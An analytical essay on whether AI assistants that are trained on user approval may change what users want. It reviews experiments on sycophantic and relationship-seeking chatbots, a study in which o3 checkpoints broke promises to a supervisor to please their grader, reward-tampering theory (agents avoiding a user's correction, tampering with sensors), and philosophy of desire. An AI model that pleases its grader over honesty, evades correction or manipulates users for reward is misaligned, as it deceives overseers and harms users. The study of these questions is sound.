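Studies of simulated users cannot establish how real people change. Several recent experiments have randomly assigned people to chatbots that interact in different ways and measured what those people thought or wanted afterwards.

Flattery can change people's judgement in a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in a companion experiment, in which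 804 people read an account of an imaginary dispute and a single reply to it.

The imaginary disputes came from Reddit cases where the forum had judged the person to be at fault, so the flattering replies were misleading by the forum's standard. The real conflicts had no such verdict. People's lower willingness to apologise might count as a change in what they want, but the researchers measured it straight after the conversation, and people who think they are right have less reason to apologise even if they care about the relationship as much as ever. The comparison chatbot challenged people, which may also explain part of the difference.

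In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with that last problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants. In the longest, they assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

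This is some evidence that people's wants changed, because they became more inclined to seek advice from a machine. But the difference appeared early and then persisted, so it may partly reflect people quickly discovering that the chatbot was pleasant to talk to. It is less clear whether the chatbot made them easier to please. They seem to have become slightly harder for their friends to satisfy. But they felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Participants were therefore rating similar conversations higher on one measure. Other measures, such as mood after the conversation, stayed level or fell slightly.

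Many people like flattery without any such preparation, so a chatbot rewarded for being chosen would not need to change its users. In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots briefly, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The best evidence that a chatbot can change what its users want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity so that it either sought a personal relationship with the user, through humour, claimed feelings and talk about itself, or avoided one. In one group, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. At the end,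 those with a relationship-seeking version scored 5.8 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale of interest in future AI companionship, after adjusting for their interest at the start. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the same comparison showed no significant effect a month later.

But people did not come to like the relationship-seeking chatbot more. In the first session they rated it 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, and by the twentieth only 4 points more. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew faster with the relationship-seeking chatbot. Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happened to one additional person for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. A month of such conversations had no detectable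 effect on emotional or social health.

If a person comes to want a chatbot more but enjoy it less, the effect on the chatbot's reward depends on how developers score it. The reward falls over time if it comes from users' ratings of every conversation, but rises if it comes from continued use. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction would discourage this change in users only if the company measured satisfaction separately from people's tendency to return.

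### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

The researchers in these experiments deliberately made their chatbots flattering or relationship-seeking, through instructions or by adjusting the model. Their results show that such chatbots can affect people, but not that training on approval would lead a chatbot to pursue those effects. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot could have learned only to repeat whatever had earned high ratings. A model that works out what its grader wants, and acts on that, could try things that training had never rewarded.

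Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model tries to please its grader. They used versions saved at different points in one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a model tries to please its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

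In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A copy of a late version that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, while a copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty did so 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, showed the same trend on average. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or the company's leadership.

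Reinforcement learning can make a model more willing to mislead someone when it expects its grader to reward the result. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the grader was an automated program, not a person. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on simpler habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat. They varied what the models believed about the grader's preferences but gave the models no way to change those preferences.

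## Changing the human compared with tampering with a sensor

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. It can sweep the floor or drop a cloth over the lens. Dropping the cloth takes a second, and the robot then earns a point every minute. Covering the lens is an example of *wireheading*, which means raising a reward signal by interfering with what produces it instead of doing the intended task.

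Most of the fixes that researchers have devised for wireheading do not protect Alice from an assistant that soothes her until she stops caring about her diet, even though this seems much like tampering with a sensor. The fixes depend on ways in which a camera differs from a person.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study wireheading with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can reprogram. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

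The agent does not know at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Trying the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent has to be 67 per cent sure of the box before it switches, and if the average is 0.9, it has to be 91 per cent sure. Raising the reward for honest work only delays the switch, because exploration can bring p as close to 1 as the agent needs, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes in restating the argument.

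Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would show itself the goal being reached, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself predictable observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would stop using the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world.

Once the box is set to 1, the task no longer affects the reinforcement learner's reward. If the environment can also rewrite the learner's code, the main threat to its reward is losing that code, and Ring and Orseau argue that under some conditions it would behave exactly like an agent built only to survive. Alice's assistant never becomes that independent of her, because it still has to order the fast food after changing what she wants.

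### Where an agent can interfere

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) classifies tampering by the part of the reward process that the agent interferes with. In its main example, an agent pushes objects around a grid. It should earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose a point for each rock.

*Input tampering* changes the observations that go into the reward function. In one version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The pictures move with the agent, so it fills its view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the reward for diamonds that aren't there.

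*Reward function tampering* changes the rule that turns observations into reward. In another version, the program wrongly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent comes by. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. It earns the most reward by setting both to +1 and bringing in every rock and diamond. More subtly, it can walk round the user so that the correction never happens. Avoiding the correction is *feedback tampering*, which means interfering with what trains or updates the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a form of reward function tampering.

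An agent can get an undeserved reward without tampering. If the designer mistakenly gave some situation a high reward, an agent that seeks out that situation is exploiting a bad rule but has not altered anything.

Suppose the diamond collector could talk, and persuaded its user to want rocks. Its camera would work, its program would be intact, and the user's feedback would reach it without interference, but that feedback would now favour rocks.

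| What the agent changes | Diamond collector | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens | Records salads that Alice never ate |
| Reward function | Switches the reward for rocks from −1 to +1 | Edits its software so that every rating counts as ten |
| Feedback | Walks round the user who would correct it | Asks for ratings only on her good days |
| The person | Persuades the user to want rocks | Soothes Alice until she stops caring about her diet |

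Deceiving someone belongs nearer the top of this table than the bottom. A false calorie count misinforms Alice without changing her standards, much as the taped pictures give the reward function false input without changing the function.

### Steering what it learns about its goal

Feedback tampering is the closest of these to changing a person, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes it. In its example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Becoming a banker is easy and would earn 10 points by the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor would earn only 1 by the doctor's. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing, and the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

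Write P(h | π) for the probability of history h under policy π, and P(R | h) for the probability that the agent ends up with reward function R after that history. The learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy, and stays so from any point in the interaction. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts beyond the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent merely discovers them. This holds if the parents always agree. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either one leads to each career half the time. But it isn't uninfluenceable, since whenever the parents would disagree, the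 choice of parent still decides the career.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose both reward functions deduct a point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1, even though asking the father scores a point higher under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that maximising the value of an unriggable process never leads to this, but any riggable process can lead to it if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

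They also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. In one test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The agent avoided them, remained formally undecided between the careers, and took the money. It counted this as 4.9 points, but under the reward function it would have learned from either parent, the result was −0.1.

Real-time reward can produce the same sacrifice. When a person's two selves both wanted the system to leave them alone, it influenced them anyway. Each self scored this worse than being left alone, but the influence let the more generous self do the scoring. Both this system and the child gain by choosing who scores them, although the child ends up with one reward function for the whole history and real-time reward may use a different one at each step. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt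 and Hutter, 2016) had already warned that agents that learn what people value may tamper with the evidence so that it points to values that are easier to satisfy.

### What the two problems share

In both cases the score goes up without the intended improvement. The floor stays dirty, and Alice's diet gets worse. But Alice's case is a failure only if the designer wanted her to be healthy, rather than just satisfied. Covering the cleaning robot's lens is clearly a failure, because people buy the robot to clean their floors.

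The two incentives also have the same causal form. In a causal influence diagram, both appear as an unwanted path from a decision to a reward. The path runs through the camera for the robot and through the user's interests for a recommender.

Greater capability makes such paths easier to find. Everitt and colleagues expect reward tampering to become more common as agents improve, and they doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will stop a sufficiently capable agent. Isolation is even less promising for Alice, because her assistant's job is to talk to her. The robot gets the highest possible score by covering the camera lens, and better sweeping can at most equal that. In Alice's case, a more capable assistant may find better ways to change her and also better ways to help her eat well, so its growing skill does not by itself determine which scores higher.

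### Where the comparison fails

A covered camera gives a false reading, and anyone who lifts the cloth can see the dirt. But Alice's later ratings may be entirely true, since she does end up satisfied. Everitt and Hutter compare wireheading to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Soothing Alice is more like putting milk in the fridge. Better measurement would expose an assistant that bullied her into giving high ratings she didn't mean, but not one that soothed her.

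Another difference is that a camera has a correct setting, determined by what its owner uses it for, while a person may have none. To learn someone's "true reward function", if there is one, developers would have to correct the person's feedback for every bias, as Carroll and colleagues point out, or put the person in an ideal state for judging. Researchers have shown that behaviour alone is not generally enough to separate people's biases from their goals, and the ideal observer described by the philosopher Roderick Firth would have to know everything. Even without one correct setting, some settings are better than others. A doctor can recognise starvation although there is no single ideal weight for a human being, and most people would distrust a judgement that someone made while drugged or terrified.

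People change legitimately when they learn things or hear good arguments. Sensors and reward functions can also change legitimately, as when technicians recalibrate cameras or users correct reward functions. But legitimate changes are harder to separate from tampering in people. Everitt and colleagues allow for legitimate changes by defining tampering relative to conditions that the designer relies on. In the grid, the agent must not walk round the user or step on the switching squares. A designer could try to write similar conditions for people, such as no lies and no threats, but there is no agreed list, and philosophers still debate which changes in values are legitimate. A designer can also forbid the robot to touch its camera and leave recalibration to others, but an assistant that never affected what Alice thought could hardly answer her questions.

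Finally, a person can be wronged. A robot that covers its camera lens harms its owner, who wanted a clean floor, but doesn't wrong the camera. Alice is both the source of the score and the person the assistant should serve. If it frightens her with invented symptoms, she has a complaint even if the trick fails and earns no reward, and perhaps even if it improves her diet. She can also consent to being changed, as people do when they hire a coach. The reward doesn't reflect whether she has been wronged or has consented, so the assistant could still wrong her even if it gained nothing from changing her.

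### From electrodes to education

How much these differences matter depends on the kind of change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy, and which does so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Everitt and colleagues cite work from the 1950s in which rats with such electrodes became addicted to pressing a button for stimulation and neglected food and sleep. They report similar effects in human patients.

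Constantly stimulating a person to feel pleasure is the change in a person most like covering a camera's lens. Everitt and Hutter model the most extreme wireheading as a function that returns the same reward whatever the true reward would be. Similarly, a person under constant stimulation might feel wonderful whether the AI cured a disease or did nothing, so the AI could no longer use their pleasure to judge its work. But the person would really feel that pleasure, while the robot's camera shows a clean floor that doesn't exist.

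Education changes people in a way that is very unlike tampering with a sensor. A student who learns to spot weak arguments takes in more of what an essay contains when judging it, and becomes harder to please with bad ones. Students also usually know that a course will change how they think, and many enrol for that reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Treating all change as tampering would prevent such systems from doing their jobs well.

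Influenced Bob is an intermediate case. His ratings still depend on what the system does, unlike the readings of a stuck sensor. But if he has stopped caring whether what he reads is true, his ratings no longer respond to a fact that used to affect them. We can therefore ask whether a change makes a person's evaluations respond to more or fewer of the relevant facts. This distinguishes the electrode from the lesson in argument, but it doesn't help much with a new taste for jazz.

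### Is the user part of the reward process?

Researchers disagree about whether changing a user is reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. In their view, such algorithms already tamper with their reward process if this hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content.

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as a form of *transition tampering*. They argue that the user is part of the recommender's environment. The reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into points, and nothing the recommender shows people alters that rule. When users' interests change, the probability that a given recommendation leads to a click changes, and that probability is part of the transition function. They understand why someone might call this reward tampering,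 since the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns reward. But they add that models of reward tampering assume an intended setting that the agent's actions don't change, and a user's interests do not stay fixed in this way.

This describes recommenders accurately, but it doesn't settle every case. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that one can't tell from an ordinary Markov decision process whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because the answer depends on which part of the environment one regards as the reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' model, θ determines how the person scores an outcome and also changes through the transition rule, so the person is part of both the reward function and the state. If users rate each of a chatbot's replies by pressing a button, one can call the user the reward function, or say that the reward function is a fixed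 program that counts button presses. The optimal policy is the same under either description. The practical risk of using the word "reward" is that one may assume fixes designed for sensors and software will work on people.

### Why most fixes do not transfer

One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still track where the real diamonds are. In Alice's case, this could stop the assistant from earning reward by recording imaginary salads, provided the reward function interprets the assistant's beliefs correctly. It would not stop the assistant from soothing her, because the assistant would correctly believe that she was satisfied.

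A designer could also score the whole history, including how Alice came to want what she wants. Everitt and colleagues show that some reward function of this kind can encourage the intended behaviour whenever a reliable policy for the task exists. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, and programming the policy directly would usually be easier. For Alice, the designer would first need to know which ways of changing her mind were acceptable.

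Remedies for reward function tampering try to remove the agent's gain from altering its goal. Everitt and colleagues analyse four:

- An agent judges the future by its present reward function and takes into account that a later change of goal would change its behaviour. It has no reason to corrupt the function but may protect it from correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
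- An agent judges the future by its present reward function but plans as if that function would guide all its later actions. It neither seeks nor resists changes. In the grid, it lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds.
- A *direct learner* treats what the user really wants as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it.
- A *counterfactual* agent pursues the goal it would have received if it had followed some safe, fixed policy.

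Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual remedy with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been written there had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

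Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of these remedies fail for recommenders: the agent that may protect its goal, the direct learner and the counterfactual agent. All three assume *uninformativity*, which means that the hidden facts about what the user wants do not affect the states the agent observes next. In a recommender, those facts are the user's interests. They affect the clicks the recommender observes, and it cannot learn without a record of those clicks.

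Direct learning assumes that what the user really wants already exists and that the agent cannot change it. Everitt and Hutter's own remedy allows an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see afterwards match its beliefs about the true values, and it similarly assumes that those values don't depend on the state the agent brings about. Both assumptions are false if talking to Alice changes her values, however honest her feedback is.

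### The price of a fixed model

The remaining remedy transfers more easily. A designer would learn a model of the user's preferences, hold it fixed, and reward the recommender for the engagement the model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. For the strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the model would predict 12 clicks from thirty left-wing articles, and 0.3 fewer for each one replaced with a right-wing article. The recommender would therefore earn less reward by polarising this user with right-wing articles, even if the real user would go on to click far more often.

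But the model goes out of date. If this user came to like centrist articles without prompting, and would now click on 60 per cent of them, the model would still predict 10 per cent, and the recommender would keep offering left-wing ones. Updating the model from the user's clicks would let the recommender's influence back in. Avoiding this requires knowing how the user's interests would have developed without that influence, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem despite some progress.

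The protection also weakens when the score depends on what the person does. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward function cannot directly affect the state of the world. A reward model stored on a computer may satisfy this assumption, but Alice's actual wants do not, because they determine what she eats. If the assistant is scored by the preferences she had on the first day, it no longer gains by soothing her, but it gains whenever she chooses a salad, so it may have an incentive to keep her anxious about her health.

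Carroll and colleagues find the same problem with Bob. If the developers learn his preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, and he later happens to lose interest, the best policy under his old preferences is to convert him again. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because once converted he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a system that scores outcomes by the original ambition of the man who longs to be a poet pushes him into that life and keeps him there, although he now rates every step of it at −10.

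## Why theories of welfare as satisfied desire seem to favour easy desires

All these remedies treat the soothing of Alice as something to prevent. Yet once she has stopped caring about her diet, she gets what she wants nearly every day. If she had kept her resolution, she would have spent weeks wanting something she might never have achieved. Some philosophers hold that a good life is one in which people get what they want, and on that view the assistant may have done her a favour. (A bad diet could also make her ill, which would frustrate many of her other desires. Suppose for now that it doesn't.)

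### The argument for easy desires

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. Hedonistic theories favour the happiest life. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. *Desire-satisfaction theory* holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied.

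On these theories, a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that the person need not know or feel anything about the match. If the assistant tells Alice that her 900-calorie burger had 400 calories, she may feel content, but her desire to eat lightly remains unsatisfied, so the lie counts against the assistant. Soothing her is different, because once soothed, she actually gets what she wants.

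The argument for giving her easier desires has three premises:

1. A person's life goes better the more their desires are satisfied, with stronger desires counting for more.
2. It makes no difference where a desire came from.
3. Some desires are easier to satisfy than others of the same strength.

So replacing someone's hard desires with equally strong easy ones makes their life better.

The third premise is hard to deny. Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* supports the second premise by defending a version of the theory that counts people's actual desires. Critics say that some desires are defective, for instance because they are ill-informed, pointless or artificially aroused. Heathwood replies that each kind is either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can accommodate. Discounting every desire with an outside cause would also be awkward, since parents, friends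 and advertisers have influenced most of what people want. Other philosophers restrict which desires count, and some of their restrictions would exclude Alice's.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, distinguishes the first premise from a weaker claim, that someone who already has a desire is better off if it is satisfied than if it is frustrated. Nearly every desire theorist accepts the weaker claim, but it leaves open whether gaining or losing a desire is good for anyone. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, takes up a similar distinction from Brian Barry, who compared it to the difference between making people happy and making happy people. The argument for easy desires depends on the value of creating new desires that are satisfied, because Alice has no taste for guilt-free fast food until the assistant gives her one.

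Parfit offers a reason to count desires that a person would have in only one of the available lives. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Whichever he chooses, he will never regret it. If the absence of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit's solution is to consider the preferences he would have in both cases and compare their strength. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening. By the same test, if soothed Alice would be gladder of her life than resolute Alice would be of hers, soothing her was good for her. (This assumes that the strengths are comparable, which is as doubtful here as it was for Bob's scores.)

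### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit then describes a case where this way of counting goes wrong. Someone says they will improve your life by getting you addicted to a drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will have an intense craving for a dose. The craving doesn't feel good or bad at first, but it becomes very painful if it lasts more than an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug and can inject it immediately. The injections don't feel good or bad either, and the rest of your life stays the same.

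You would probably rather not become an addict, and you would go on regretting it, but perhaps only mildly, since the only drawbacks are the nuisance of carrying supplies and perhaps a dislike of being addicted to anything. Suppose the regret has a strength of 3 and the morning desire for the drug a strength of 10. If we add the strength of each satisfied desire and subtract the strength of each frustrated one, the drug leaves you 7 points better off every day. Parfit finds this implausible, and so would most people. He made the injections neither pleasant nor painful so that nobody could defend the result by appealing to how the injections feel.

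Parfit shows that repairing the theory by ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have goes too far. Someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. Under the repaired theory, that desire would not count, so great pain could not be bad for anyone.

Alice's case is in one respect harder for critics of the theory than the addict's, because critics can cite the addict's continuing regret about the change, whereas Alice has no regrets.

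### Sour grapes and small mercies

The drug creates a desire, but people can also lose desires that they cannot satisfy. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, which someone forms by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox may have acquired a false belief about the grapes without any change in what he wants, or his taste may have changed so that grapes of that kind no longer appeal to him.

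Elster asked why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy wants if those arrangements have shaped the wants. By that standard, the fox in the fable loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Likewise, if soothing Alice made her content with fast food, her contentment can hardly justify the soothing.

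The economist Amartya Sen raised the same concern about poverty. He observed that people who have been deprived for a long time, such as beggars, landless labourers and women under their husbands' control, often learn to want little and to enjoy small mercies. A government that measured welfare by satisfied desires might conclude that they were doing reasonably well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a village in southern India that had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government education programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about these conditions, because they knew no other way to live. Afterwards they were much more discontented and demanded clean water and electricity from local officials.

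Hardship made these women easy to please, though nobody intended it. Their low expectations made it easier for officials to leave them without water.

### Four ways of counting

Whether desire-satisfaction theory approves of such changes depends on how it combines satisfied and frustrated desires into a level of welfare. Hemmerich compares four rules. Write D for the strength of a desire and S for the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The rules are:

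- *totalism*, the strength of all satisfied desires: Σ DS;
- *differentialism*, satisfied strength minus frustrated strength: Σ DS − Σ D(1 − S);
- *proportionalism*, the share of total strength that is satisfied: Σ DS / Σ D;
- *antifrustrationism*, minus the strength of all frustrated desires: −Σ D(1 − S).

Alice might have any of three desires. Desire A, to recover her health, has a strength of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being satisfied. Desire B, a mild liking for tap water, has a strength of 2 and is certain to be satisfied. Desire C, a craving for fast food that the assistant has induced, has a strength of 10 and is also certain to be satisfied. The table shows the average result if each were her only desire.

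| Rule | A: strength 10, 20% chance | B: strength 2, certain | C: induced, strength 10, certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied strength | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | −6 | 2 | 10 |
| Share satisfied | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Minus frustration | −8 | 0 | 0 |

C comes first under the first two rules and ties for first under the others. The formulas don't include where a desire came from or what it is for. If Alice were certain to recover her health, A would score the same as C under every rule. Any advantage the craving has therefore comes from the chance that her wish for health won't be satisfied.

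The rules disagree about whether a weak, safe desire is better than a strong, risky one. Under the first rule, A and B tie, and A would be better if Alice's chance of recovery were any higher than 20 per cent. Under the second, a strong desire with less than an even chance of success lowers her welfare on average, so she would be better off with no desire at all. Under the last two, any desire that is certain to be satisfied is better than any risky one, even if the certain desire is weak and the risky one is important.

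B and C tie under the share rule only because the table shows each desire on its own. Suppose Alice also has other desires with a total strength of 20, and three-quarters of that strength is satisfied. Adding A lowers her share from 0.75 to 0.57, adding B raises it to 0.77, and adding C raises it to 0.83. In general, a new desire raises her share only if her chance of satisfying it is higher than the share she already has.

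Each day, Parfit's drug brings a satisfied desire of strength 10 and a frustrated one of strength 3, so the satisfied share of these two alone is 10/13, or about 0.77. Under the share rule, the drug benefits people whose share from the rest of their lives is lower than that and harms everyone else. It would be odd to recommend addiction only to people who were already doing badly.

The results are different for sour grapes. If the fox loses a desire for grapes that had a strength of 10, he gains nothing under the first rule, because an unsatisfied desire never added anything. Under the second and fourth rules, he gains 10 points. Under those two rules, the education programme in Nussbaum's village also harms the women until the water arrives, because it gave them unsatisfied desires.

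The easiest desires to satisfy are those that the world already satisfies. Hemmerich calls these *trivially satisfied* and gives the example of an adult who forms a desire to live past the age of five. People do have some desires of this kind. As a schoolboy, Hemmerich heard of a famous equation linking several basic constants of mathematics and wanted it to be true because it was beautiful, and it was already true. Under the first two rules, forming any such desire makes a person better off, and under the third it does so unless all their desires are already satisfied.

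Zinke takes this to its limit with an imaginary *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, they strongly want it to have died on a Tuesday. Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) describes such a person as someone who approves of everything that happens, has no reason to change anything, and so sinks into lethargy. Forrester argues that desire-satisfaction theory wrongly recommends entering the machine, much as hedonism recommends a machine that simulates pleasant experiences.

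### Antifrustrationism

A desire theorist could block much of this by denying that new satisfied desires are worth anything. Fehige (1998) defends this position in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* and calls it antifrustrationism. On this view, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Peter Singer once tentatively proposed a similar view and compared it to a ledger, where creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying the preference only cancels it.

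This rule gives a better result in the drug case. The morning desires add nothing and the regret subtracts 3 points a day, so the addict is worse off. The adjustment machine's second step, filling people with desires for whatever is the case, becomes pointless. An assistant that followed the rule would have no reason to give Alice a craving.

But it would still have a reason to remove her wish for health, because that wish scores −8 on average and Alice would score 0 without it. The rule scores losing a desire the same as satisfying it, so it favours removal when only removal is certain. Hemmerich illustrates this with Beth, who is in prison and longs to be free. She could escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that would permanently remove her desire for freedom. Suppose the desire has a strength of 10 and the tunnel works 95 per cent of the time. The tunnel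 then scores −0.5 on average and the pill scores 0, so under the rule she should take the pill.

Hemmerich finds this absurd, and says that none of the other rules has this result. That is true of the first two, which give the tunnel 9.5 and 9 points and the pill nothing. But the share rule also ranks the pill above the tunnel if more than 95 per cent of Beth's other desires, weighted by strength, are satisfied, because the tunnel then lowers her average share.

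Depression raises a similar problem. Hemmerich describes Anna, who has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. Because she has no frustrated desires, antifrustrationism and the share rule both give her the highest possible score. The first two rules also give her a positive score, but a low one if she has only one modest desire.

Antifrustrationism also implies that nobody's welfare can be above zero. If zero marks the point at which life stops being worth living, one small disappointment puts a life below it. Singer suggested adding a fixed allowance for ordinary frustration, but conceded that this seemed ad hoc. According to Hemmerich, Fehige accepts the gloomy conclusion instead.

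Hemmerich doubts that a fifth rule would avoid all these problems. If gaining new satisfied desires is good for people, gaining trivial ones should be too. But if gaining new satisfied desires is not good for people, it is hard to see how anything could make Anna better off, since all her desires are already satisfied.

### The case for wanting less

Many people have thought that wanting less is wise. Epicurus told a friend who hoped to make a young man rich to reduce the man's desires instead of adding to his money. The Stoic Epictetus taught his students to wish for events to happen as they do, instead of demanding that events match their wishes. Buddhist teaching traces suffering to craving and aims to end craving.

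Epictetus's advice seems to support using the desire machine, but his reasons were quite different. Stoics held that only virtue is truly good, and that health and wealth matter much less than people think. Someone who accepts this still has plenty to do, because acting well is up to them and takes constant effort. Epicurus recommended simple desires because he thought they led to a calm and pleasant life. Buddhists would be unlikely to welcome an extra craving each morning, even with plentiful supplies to satisfy it. None of these traditions treats satisfying a desire as good in itself, whatever the desire is for. They support the view that people are often better off wanting less, but they don't support adopting desires just because they are easy to satisfy.

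The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences on grounds closer to desire-satisfaction theory. He argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. If someone who cannot have one career comes to prefer another, and endorses the new preference on reflection, its origin is no reason to call it second-rate. He also disputes the view that people who lower their aspirations to avoid frustration are wasting their lives.

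This seems right about much of ordinary life. Most people who wanted to be astronauts at seven have lost nothing by giving up the idea. Forrester points out that if people judged every change of desire by the desires they had before it, they would have to see growing up as a mistake.

It is hard to say what counts as reflection. People can endorse irrational preferences, as Bruckner acknowledges, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be too demanding. Nussbaum's villagers might well have endorsed their modest wants before the education programme, simply because they knew of no alternative. Elster's answer depends more on how preferences change. He contrasts the fox, whose tastes change through a process he doesn't notice, with people who deliberately shape their own characters. Alice would pass this test if she decided that worrying about food was spoiling her life and set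 out to stop, but not if her assistant calmed her down without her noticing what it was doing.

### When someone else does the adjusting

Changing another person's desires is not always wrong. Zinke's example is Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so a loving parent might encourage her to take up painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Zinke suggests satisfying people's actual preferences first, and changing them only if satisfying them is impossible. This principle would allow the parent to redirect Ann but rule out the adjustment machine. Alice's wish for health is difficult but not impossible to satisfy, so under this principle, the assistant should keep encouraging her.

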